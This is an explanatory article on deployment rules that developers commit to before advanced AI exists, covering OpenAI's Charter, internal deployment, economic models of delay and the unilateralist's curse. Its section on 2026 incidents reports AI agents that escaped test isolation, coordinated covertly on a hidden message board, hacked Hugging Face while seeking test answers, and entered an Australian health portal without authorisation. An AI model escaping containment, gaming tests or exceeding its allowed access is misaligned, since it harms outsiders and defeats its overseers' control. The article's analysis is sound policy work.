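# Pre-committed deployment rules for advanced AI systems

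## What is a deployment rule decided in advance?

A pre-committed deployment rule sets out how people may use an AI system that has not yet been built. Those who will make or use the system adopt the rule early, intending it to bind them later, when the system works and they badly want to switch it on. Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

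People disagree on a more exact definition of AGI, which matters to anyone drafting a rule that starts when AGI arrives. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Google DeepMind definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2023 contract with its investor Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to press reports retold in the Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). Reaching AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft.

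The two companies cut that link on 27 April 2026. On 3 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with a welcome to the "AGI era". He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that, for him personally, OpenAI was there. The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is openly hostile to OpenAI, objects that the launch materials had no result from GDPval. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, and the closest the company has to a test of its Charter definition of AGI. The newsletter's writer grants that a high score would not have proved AGI either. Still, the episode is a warning to drafters that a rule starting "at AGI", with no test attached, starts whenever someone in authority declares that AGI has arrived.

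### Deployment starts before release

Deployment means putting an AI system to use in a way that affects the world. A developer can deploy a system internally, by using it within the company before or without releasing it to anyone else. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research group Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, treat a tool as in development while engineers are still building it, and as internally deployed once it performs tasks and produces value for the company.

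A rule that covers only public release comes too late for a system's earliest uses. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do part of their work may be worth more to the company used internally than sold, and whoever automates that work first can pull further ahead. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the share at his company at about 90 per cent, and OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These figures and goals come from the companies themselves, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about internal use. Their prediction that some of the best systems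 will never be released rests more on companies' incentives than on observed cases.

Employees also work with a different system from the one customers get. Before release, a developer usually trains a model to refuse harmful requests and adds filters. Kwon and Casper describe how companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a system edit experimental code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. They call internal deployment "upstream" of release. If a company uses its strongest system to design the next one, choices that no outsider sees determine what the public later receives, and when. A rule that covers only release could work perfectly and still not govern those larger choices.

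Legislation only partly covers companies' internal use of AI systems. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European frameworks of 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill, would let regulators enforce its rules only after a company released a system to outsiders. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use, but their coverage depends on the word "extensively", which neither law defines. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those whose sole purpose is scientific research.

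### The parts of a rule

A complete rule has six parts, whatever its scope. In an invented example with all six, a company declares that once a model can do a week of its engineers' work without help, it will keep that model off the company's own research until an outside evaluator confirms that staff can detect and stop misbehaviour. Only the board may suspend the rule, and only by a published vote. If the company breaks the rule, it must shut the model down and inform the regulator.

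| Part | Question to settle | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Whom does the rule bind? | The company, including its research staff |
| Trigger | What event or measurement brings the rule into force? | A model does a week of an engineer's work unaided |
| Condition | What must hold before use may go ahead? | An outside evaluator confirms that staff can detect and stop misbehaviour |
| Action | What must the party do, or not do? | Keep the model off the company's own research |
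| Waiver and revision | Who may suspend or change the rule, and how? | The board, by a published vote |
| Breach | What follows if the party breaks the rule? | Shutdown and a report to the regulator |

The trigger in a deployment rule determines whether a system is powerful enough for the rule to apply, and the condition determines whether it is safe enough to use. If a test underestimates the system's abilities, the rule is not triggered, so nobody checks the safeguards.

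If a company publishes the first four parts but leaves out the provisions on waiver and breach, the result still looks like a rule until someone wants an exception.

### Five kinds of rule

Rules differ in what they demand, and one document can mix several kinds.

One kind of rule bans a step until certain conditions are shown to be met. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes that developers should not go beyond successive capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability fixed in advance, until they have demonstrated sufficient safeguards. The company would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and the first condition would depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

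Under an if-then commitment, the developer carries on as usual by default but promises to take a stated step if a stated capability or event appears, such as tightening security if tests show that a model can find serious software flaws by itself. Most company safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. The difference from a plain ban matters most when nobody has tested the system, because a ban keeps it off while an if-then commitment lets it stay on.

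A limit on uses allows a system to run but rules out certain purposes. For example, OpenAI's Charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". A consent requirement means that the user also needs someone else's approval. For example, a company might need a government agency to sign off before it lets a system run the company's research.

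A duty to share benefits concerns the proceeds, as with OpenAI's early cap on investors' returns, which for Microsoft was 100 times its initial investment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI described the cap both as a way to share benefits and as a check on its own incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI later dropped the cap. In Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability recounts that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business with no cap on profits. In October 2025, OpenAI reached an agreement to convert.

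### The deployment problem

Deployment rules decided in advance are meant to address what Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called the deployment problem. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky (2022) asked what an organisation should do if it might be about to develop extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI. He distinguished this from the alignment problem, the technical question of how to build a system that behaves as its designers intend.

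An organisation that races ahead may cause a global catastrophe, but if it holds back, a less careful competitor may simply deploy instead. Even a developer whose own system is powerful and safe has to deal with others who are building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every runner.

He assumes that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress could arrive this century, that there is a serious risk such systems will form aims of their own, and that it may be hard to tell whether a given system has. Readers who doubt the risk of hostile aims will find the problem less serious, because an organisation with good reason to trust its system has less reason to wait.

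Karnofsky divides AI developers, crudely by his own account, into cautious and incautious ones. He hopes the cautious ones together stay strong enough to contain the rest, which they could not do if they stopped building. So he wants them to keep building, hold back a system while it might cause a catastrophe, and deploy it urgently once it is safe, for example to patch security holes before someone else's system exploits them.

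Karnofsky writes that, in theory, a developer should deploy an AI system when the risks of not deploying it are greater than the risks of deploying it. He adds that both are hard to assess and that developers will easily persuade themselves that their own systems are safer than other people's. That bias is a reason to set the terms for deployment before anyone has to estimate the risks. Karnofsky urges AI projects to build, well ahead of time, governance that can make decisions against their commercial interest. He also suggests that competitors make deals, ranging from sharing safety information to merging, and warns that they would have to design these deals carefully to comply with antitrust law.

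### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI had published the outline of such a deal four years earlier. In its Charter, still on its website in June 2026, OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. It leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

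This is an if-then commitment, and an unusually demanding one for a company to make. It specifies who is bound, what triggers the commitment and what they must then do, though each is loosely defined.

The party making the promise is "we", which in 2018 meant a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and in October 2025 it split into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, the OpenAI Group. According to Mint, the Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group's stock. The Charter does not specify which of the two must keep the promise.

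The trigger is the most developed part of the clause, since it specifies a probability and a period, but it would be very hard to apply. Someone has to estimate a rival project's odds of success, even though the rival may be using its best systems only internally. Someone also has to decide whether the rival is "value-aligned", and the Charter contains no test for that. By default OpenAI makes these judgments, and it has the most to lose if the clause applies. The words "before we do" narrow the clause further, because a company that believes it is ahead never has to step aside. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the clause can no longer apply.

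"Stop competing" might mean ending work on the most capable models, withdrawing products, or something less. "Assisting" might mean lending researchers and computing power, or only sharing safety results. In 2023 OpenAI paraphrased the clause as a promise to help other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them", which suggests the more modest reading.

The clause sets no condition that the assisted project must meet before it uses AGI, and no point at which OpenAI may start competing again. It is incomplete as a deployment rule because it affects who reaches AGI but doesn't settle what they may do with it. The Charter also has no procedure for waiving or revising the promise, no outside body to monitor it, and no penalty for breaking it.

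OpenAI's later statements leave the clause's status unclear. On 26 April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise to step aside. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The passage sets no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also writes that OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions, and he promises to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. He does not explain in the post what became of the Charter clause.

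Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the company had not taken the Charter down two months later. But when OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda on 3 June, it named the five new principles as the guide to its work. The company has neither repealed the old promise nor relied on it in these newer statements.

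OpenAI has since asked for a different sort of bargain. In September Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported his suggestion that a coordinated plan might come soon. In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it had to make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It pointed to its pause that September in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". It now wants shared standards so that the more careful companies do not fall behind, and it says it prefers a field in which many companies can succeed to a race with a sole winner. The Charter clause was written for such a race, and it left OpenAI alone to make the sacrifice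 needed to end it.

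## What harm could hasty deployment do to society?

A company that promises to step aside, or to hold back a finished system, gives up money and influence. Asking for that sacrifice makes sense only if hasty deployment could do serious harm and waiting would prevent it. Deployment is hasty when people put a system to use before they have had enough time to find its dangers and prepare for them.

The case against hasty deployment depends on three premises: capable systems can spread faster than institutions adapt, some of the harm is permanent, and extra time would reduce it. If any of them is false, the case fails. If systems spread slowly, schools, courts and regulators can adjust along the way without a special rule. If people can easily reverse the harm, it is better to deploy, watch for problems and correct them. And if nobody learns or builds anything during a delay, it only postpones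 both the harm and the benefits.

AI systems are software, so a developer can release one to millions of customers on the day it finishes testing, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. But organisations take time to start relying on a system they can access. A hospital, for example, has to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who answers for mistakes before an AI system changes much about how it treats patients. The concern that deployment will outpace the law is therefore strongest for uses that need no such reorganisation, such as attacking computer networks, flooding the internet with fabricated text, or speeding up research inside the company that built the system.

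Some harms are harder to reverse than others. Nobody can reverse a death, but other harms are permanent only because reversing them would cost too much or because people have grown used to the change. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. The method of release also matters, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has published.

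Delaying deployment helps only if someone uses the time to test the system, repair it, build defences or write laws. The people best placed to find the dangers may not disclose them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that scientists and private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little reason to report their beliefs about it truthfully. Even if a developer learned a great deal about its own system during a year's delay, the public might learn very little.

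### Misuse and failure at scale

If a developer releases a system that is very good at finding flaws in software, criminals can use it the same day. A hospital or a water company has to find out which of its programs are vulnerable, wait for their makers to repair them and then install the repairs, which can take months. Until then the attackers have the advantage. If the developer gives the system to defenders some months before everyone else, they can use the delay to fix many of the flaws before criminals can exploit them.

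A system can also do large-scale harm without any criminal involved. An accountant who misreads a tax rule harms their own clients, but when thousands of firms rely on one model, they all repeat its mistakes, and a firm that uses the same model to check its work is unlikely to notice. Testing before release will catch some of these errors, but others are so rare, or depend so much on how customers behave, that they appear only in wide use. A developer will find those sooner by releasing the system to a few customers first than by withholding it from everyone.

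### Disruption of work, law and public information

Acemoglu and Lensman include mass unemployment and disinformation among the harms that AI might do. The harm from unemployment depends heavily on how quickly AI replaces workers. If AI systems replace half the staff of some occupation over twenty years, much of the adjustment happens as older workers retire and students choose other careers. If the same change takes two years, people lose their jobs in mid-career and look for work alongside thousands of others with the same skills. The government has to pay them benefits just as it loses the taxes on their wages.

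Courts settle who is liable for a new kind of accident case by case, so the first people harmed by an AI system's bad medical advice may have no clear remedy. Readers and journalists have to learn which recordings and documents they can still trust. Companies that profit from the disruption have little reason to slow it down. Acemoglu and Lensman note that pervasive disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

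Societies can repair much of this damage with money and new laws, so the premise that harm is permanent is weaker here than for a lethal attack. A government could also compensate and retrain workers without holding back the technology. But some effects would last. A forged recording might swing an election, and a generation of pupils might leave school without learning to write.

### Concentration of power and lock-in

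Rulers and company heads depend on other people, who can refuse, resign or talk to the newspapers. If AI systems could do most of the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever controlled them would need far fewer willing helpers. A group with much stronger systems than anyone else could use them to build even stronger ones, and to rewrite the laws that others might have used to remove it from power. Its opponents could then neither vote it out nor put pressure on it by withholding their labour. The result would be lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse.

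No developer or government has done this. The argument assumes that AI can replace most human helpers and that rival states and companies would not react in time. But if both assumptions hold, the harm would outlast any that unemployment or disinformation is likely to cause.

Delaying public release can help prevent a concentration of power, but it can also make one more likely. A developer that uses its best system internally but withholds it from the public widens the gap between itself and everyone else. Nick Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause with a national security exemption could shift AI work from civilian to military control, reducing democratic oversight and increasing the risk of an AI-assisted coup. To prevent a concentration of power, a rule would have to restrict how the developer and the state use the system, as well as when customers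 get it.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could lead to an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI system or a single transformative advance.

The argument is that institutions have reason to serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When an AI system can do one of these jobs better or more cheaply, an organisation has good reason to hand the job over, and one that refuses may lose out to competitors. But each handover reduces what people can achieve by striking, resigning or withholding their taxes. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and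 those who object must work through institutions that no longer need them much. No one has to intend this outcome, and it would not be obvious at any single step that people should stop.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this path, in which widespread use of AI drives people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Because no single agent or event causes the harm, the paper recommends managing much of the risk downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's needs. A deployment rule usually applies to one system at one moment, so every system could pass its safety test while their combined use still caused the harm. A rule against this danger would have to limit particular transfers of authority, for example by requiring judges to be human, however well an AI system scored on legal questions.

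*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A recession, a war or an angry electorate could interrupt that progress. People would also keep their votes and property as long as courts upheld them, and voters might tax AI companies heavily to support everyone else. The argument for these scenarios has so far rested on incentives, with little measurement to support it, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more research and data collection.

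### What a year of waiting is worth

Even if all these dangers are real, waiting means giving up some benefits. In an invented example with arbitrary units, a harmless system yields benefits of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. The system has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case deploying it yields no benefits and causes an irreversible loss of 200.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
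|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −200 | 70 |
| Wait a year and learn for certain | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 90 | −200 | 61 |

The informative wait gives up a year's yield if the system is harmless, which reduces the payoff by 9 on average. It prevents the loss if the system is harmful, which raises the payoff by 20 on average. The uninformative wait gives up the same yield but prevents no loss, so it is the worst choice.

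If p is the chance of harm, deploying now is better than waiting to learn more only when 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 200 × p, which requires p to be below about 4.8 per cent. Two people who agree on everything else should therefore choose differently if one puts the chance of harm at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

Real tests are seldom certain. If a year of testing would reveal a harmful system with probability d, and never flag a harmless one, waiting would be worth 61 + 20d. That is more than the 70 from deploying now only if d is above 0.45, so a year of tests that would miss most harmful systems is not worth the delay. With the chance of harm at 10 per cent, deploying now is also the better choice if the loss from a harmful system is below 90, and a harm that people can mostly reverse may well be that small.

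The calculation also assumes that waiting prevents the loss. Waiting may not prevent it if a less careful competitor deploys in the meantime, as Karnofsky feared.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman model the same considerations for a whole economy, in which society can adopt a technology gradually. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may have harmful uses, which would come to light at an unpredictable date in what they call a disaster. After that, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors can return to the old technology, but others cannot.

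Society starts out not knowing whether a disaster lies ahead, and it learns by watching time pass. If μ is the probability that a disaster will come and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, at 20 per cent. They set λ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive, at 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average. The probability then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

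A planner who weighed everyone's gains and losses would switch a sector to the new technology once

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain in output, where Q_N and Q_O are the productivity of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from switching now, which is the current rate of disaster, μλ, times the probability η that the sector will be stuck, times what a stuck sector loses. That loss is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the output of the new one, added up over all future years at a discount rate of ρ. The old and new technologies improve at rates g_O and g_N.

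At first, the new technology is no better than the old one and the risk of disaster is at its highest, so no sector should switch. As years pass without a disaster, the gain from switching grows and the estimated risk falls. The sectors with the least to lose can then begin to switch, and the most dangerous ones go last. Adoption is gradual because switching everything at once would leave many sectors stuck with the new technology if a disaster came. It typically speeds up only after society has become fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

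In the model, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly when possible damages are large. A stuck sector's net damage grows along with the technology, and its present value is the current yearly damage divided by ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, that comes to about 71 times the current yearly damage if growth is 2.6 per cent, and 500 times if growth is 3.8 per cent. Faster growth also raises the benefits, but these lie so far in the future that a short delay reduces them little. In the illustration, where a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output and half the sectors are stuck, full adoption should take about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

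This result holds only if damages exceed the technology's benefits within a sector and grow in step with its productivity. Even then, it holds only after an initial period, since at first faster growth may widen the new technology's advantage enough to justify more adoption. When damages are smaller than the benefits, faster growth should speed up adoption, although a gradual start is still best. The 60-year figure is also fragile, because a growth rate of 3.8 per cent is very close to the 4 per cent discount rate, at which almost no adoption is optimal in the model.

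For anyone writing a deployment rule, the model's most questionable assumption is that society learns equally fast whether no sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without wide adoption. The assumption is wrong for errors that appear only in use, and a complete hold would then resemble the uninformative wait in the example. They suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might be better in that case, but leave this to future work. They add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse, and ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

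In the model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage they cause, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, under their assumptions, a regulator can always improve on this by barring the most dangerous sectors from the technology until a suitable date and leaving the rest free to choose.

### Harm before release: the incidents of 2026

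In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main driver.

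Fortune (2026) reports that the agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, looked for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets in order to pass it, and quotes a Hugging Face employee's conclusion that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes their 91-page analysis of how the agents worked together on a secret message board. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

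OpenAI had time before the Hugging Face break-in to learn from the behaviour that led to it, but did not. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports, from the company's own technical account, that the behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

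In June an OpenAI agent had also gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. OpenAI said its models had been trying "to look up answers" on several Australian government sites and had taken actions the company did not intend. That wording suggests a test or training task more than a customer's request, but it is not conclusive. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI did not tell his government until 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

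The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that an unreleased system can harm outsiders. A rule covering only public release could not have prevented the break-in.

Neither incident is evidence of harm to a whole society. OpenAI says its review found no sign that the agent reached patient records in Australia, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of the network. By comparison, the 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people, and the 2022 breach at the telephone company Optus affected 9.5 million customers. Those were ordinary data breaches, and Australian society withstood them. The agents at Hugging Face also did not seek power or lasting control. Their actions are relevant to misuse and failure at scale, but provide almost no evidence about unemployment, lock-in or gradual disempowerment.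 The damage could still be greater than is known, since the outside review at Hugging Face covered only one week and the Australian government learned of the intrusion from the company that made the agent.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

In the invented example, a year of waiting loses one-tenth of the benefits. If each year's benefits were worth more than about 22 instead of 10, deploying now would be better than waiting, even if the wait gave perfect information. Bostrom argues that a real delay would do great harm because people die in the meantime, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year. He expects that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if its makers succeeded in aligning it with human interests. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

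He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without it, and that a successful launch would cut mortality to the rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high because the assumed lifespan is so long. If a successful launch gave people 60 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

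Launch can also be delayed, so Bostrom next considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if the research cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year, which he puts at one in forty, adjusted for the chance that the launch would have failed anyway. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, immediate launch is best under his formula for any starting risk below about 19 per cent. At a starting risk of 20 per cent the best wait is about eight months, and at 50 per cent it is a little over nine years. Risk aversion lengthens the waits somewhat, and the prospect of a much better life afterwards shortens them.

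In a further version, Bostrom separates the time before a capable system exists from the time after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. So he favours developing the system quickly and then, in many scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the value of this plan depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Adopting a rule in advance that makes deployment depend on test results would be one way to ensure that they do.

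The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a long delay favours people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including work moving to less scrupulous developers and a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban.

Many critics object that Bostrom's calculations include only the interests of people now alive. He says himself that they do not, on their own, support any particular policy. Anyone who also values future generations will consider extinction much worse. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from that standpoint, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. Valuing future generations does not rule out every gamble, however. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble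 for humanity.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that living people want more than extra years, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their ageing parents, which favours deploying sooner, and that it is worth working out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. Other commenters suggested extending life by other means, such as anti-ageing medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress there would make a longer delay optimal, but said it has been slow.

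A more damaging objection in the same discussion is that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few people used AI to dominate everyone else for ever, the rest might live very long lives in servitude. In Bostrom's basic calculation, the most anyone can lose is about 40 years of ordinary life. Any substantial chance of permanent servitude would push the acceptable risk well below 97 per cent, and make a longer wait worthwhile if the time were spent preventing it.

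In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour fast development, but on deployment he is closer to his critics than this suggests. For many of his scenarios, he recommends the kind of short pause that a waiting period would enforce.

### The view that AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Bostrom and most of his critics assume instead that a powerful system would change the world soon after its launch.

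They distinguish inventing a technology from using it. A laboratory may improve its models every few months, but companies still have to build products around them, and customers then have to change how they work. In risky fields such as medicine, regulation and the need to earn trust slow adoption further. Electricity followed the same pattern, since factory owners had to redesign their buildings and methods before they gained much from it.

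On this view, the premise about speed is wrong for most of the economy. Regulators would have years to watch how people use AI in each field, and could then write better rules than anyone could write beforehand. A long waiting period would therefore have large downsides and prevent little harm. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan recommends that governments make society more resilient and promote the spread of AI. On catastrophic risks, he judges that "we have work to do but we're on track". He also recognises the danger that organisations will move too fast, and lists hasty adoption alongside runaway bureaucracy.

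Replies to this view mostly accept that adoption takes time but dispute the conclusions drawn from that. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan seems to expect systems resembling AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of their work. When machines took over physical labour, people still had mental work, and it is unclear what would be left if machines took over that too. A change of that size could do great harm even if it were slow. Gradual disempowerment in particular does not depend on speed, and a few decades would be enough time for it.

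The slow view also depends on where progress happens. *Lab vs. Life* considers what follows if developers cannot build AGI in isolation. Slow adoption will hold back the technology itself if developers need feedback from hospitals, offices and factories to improve their systems, but not if they can get most of the way by using AI in their own research. A company can change its own engineers' way of working within weeks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any customer adoption.

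## Why might developers deploy sooner than is good for everyone?

A developer could accept every argument for waiting and still deploy too early, because it misjudges how safe its system is or fears that a rival will deploy first. Misjudgement alone can cause premature deployment, even among developers who want only what is best for everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants to take the step only if it would do good overall, but may misjudge its value. If the step is harmful, it happens if even one member overestimates its value badly enough, which is more likely in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples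 is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose five developers have each built a similar, unsafe system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging its system safe and deploying it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the power of five, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one deploys is 41 per cent. With ten developers it is 65 per cent, even though each developer is as careful as before. If three of the five had to agree before anyone could deploy, the chance of deployment would be under 1 per cent, because three developers would have to make the same mistake.

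Requiring agreement creates the opposite error. Suppose the system is safe and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. If all five must agree, the chance that at least one mistaken objection stops deployment is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council veto as a real example, since any one of five countries can block a resolution there.

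| Votes needed to deploy | Chance of deploying an unsafe system | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority keeps both errors under 1 per cent. People who think deploying an unsafe system is much worse than withholding a safe one might prefer to require four votes, even though this would hold back a safe system about one time in twelve.

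The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the real one would depend on how harmful the system was. In the general version, V is the true value of deploying and each developer's estimate is V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, a single developer wrongly deploys a harmful system with probability p, and at least one of N developers does so with probability P:

p = 1 − F(−V) and P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

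If developers' errors are independent and normally distributed, and the harm from deploying equals one standard deviation of those errors, each developer has a 16 per cent chance (p) of wrongly judging deployment beneficial. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake (P) is about 50 per cent. If the harm is three standard deviations, P stays below 1 per cent even with five developers. The unilateralist's curse therefore matters most in close calls, and poor safety tests turn more cases into close calls.

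All these figures assume that developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on one test, they would all be right or wrong together, and would deploy an unsafe system 10 per cent of the time under any voting rule. In an intermediate case, a flaw in a shared test misleads all five developers 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise they err independently, at a rate that keeps each one's total chance of error at 10 per cent. Compared with full independence, the chance that at least one deploys falls from 41 to 27.5 per cent, but the chance that a majority approves rises from under 1 to about 5 per cent. So a second approval adds little if both evaluators ran the same test.

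A vote among developers can also be skewed toward deployment, because people who thought the technology too dangerous to build never became developers and so have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the vote might include others who can judge deployment or would be affected by it.

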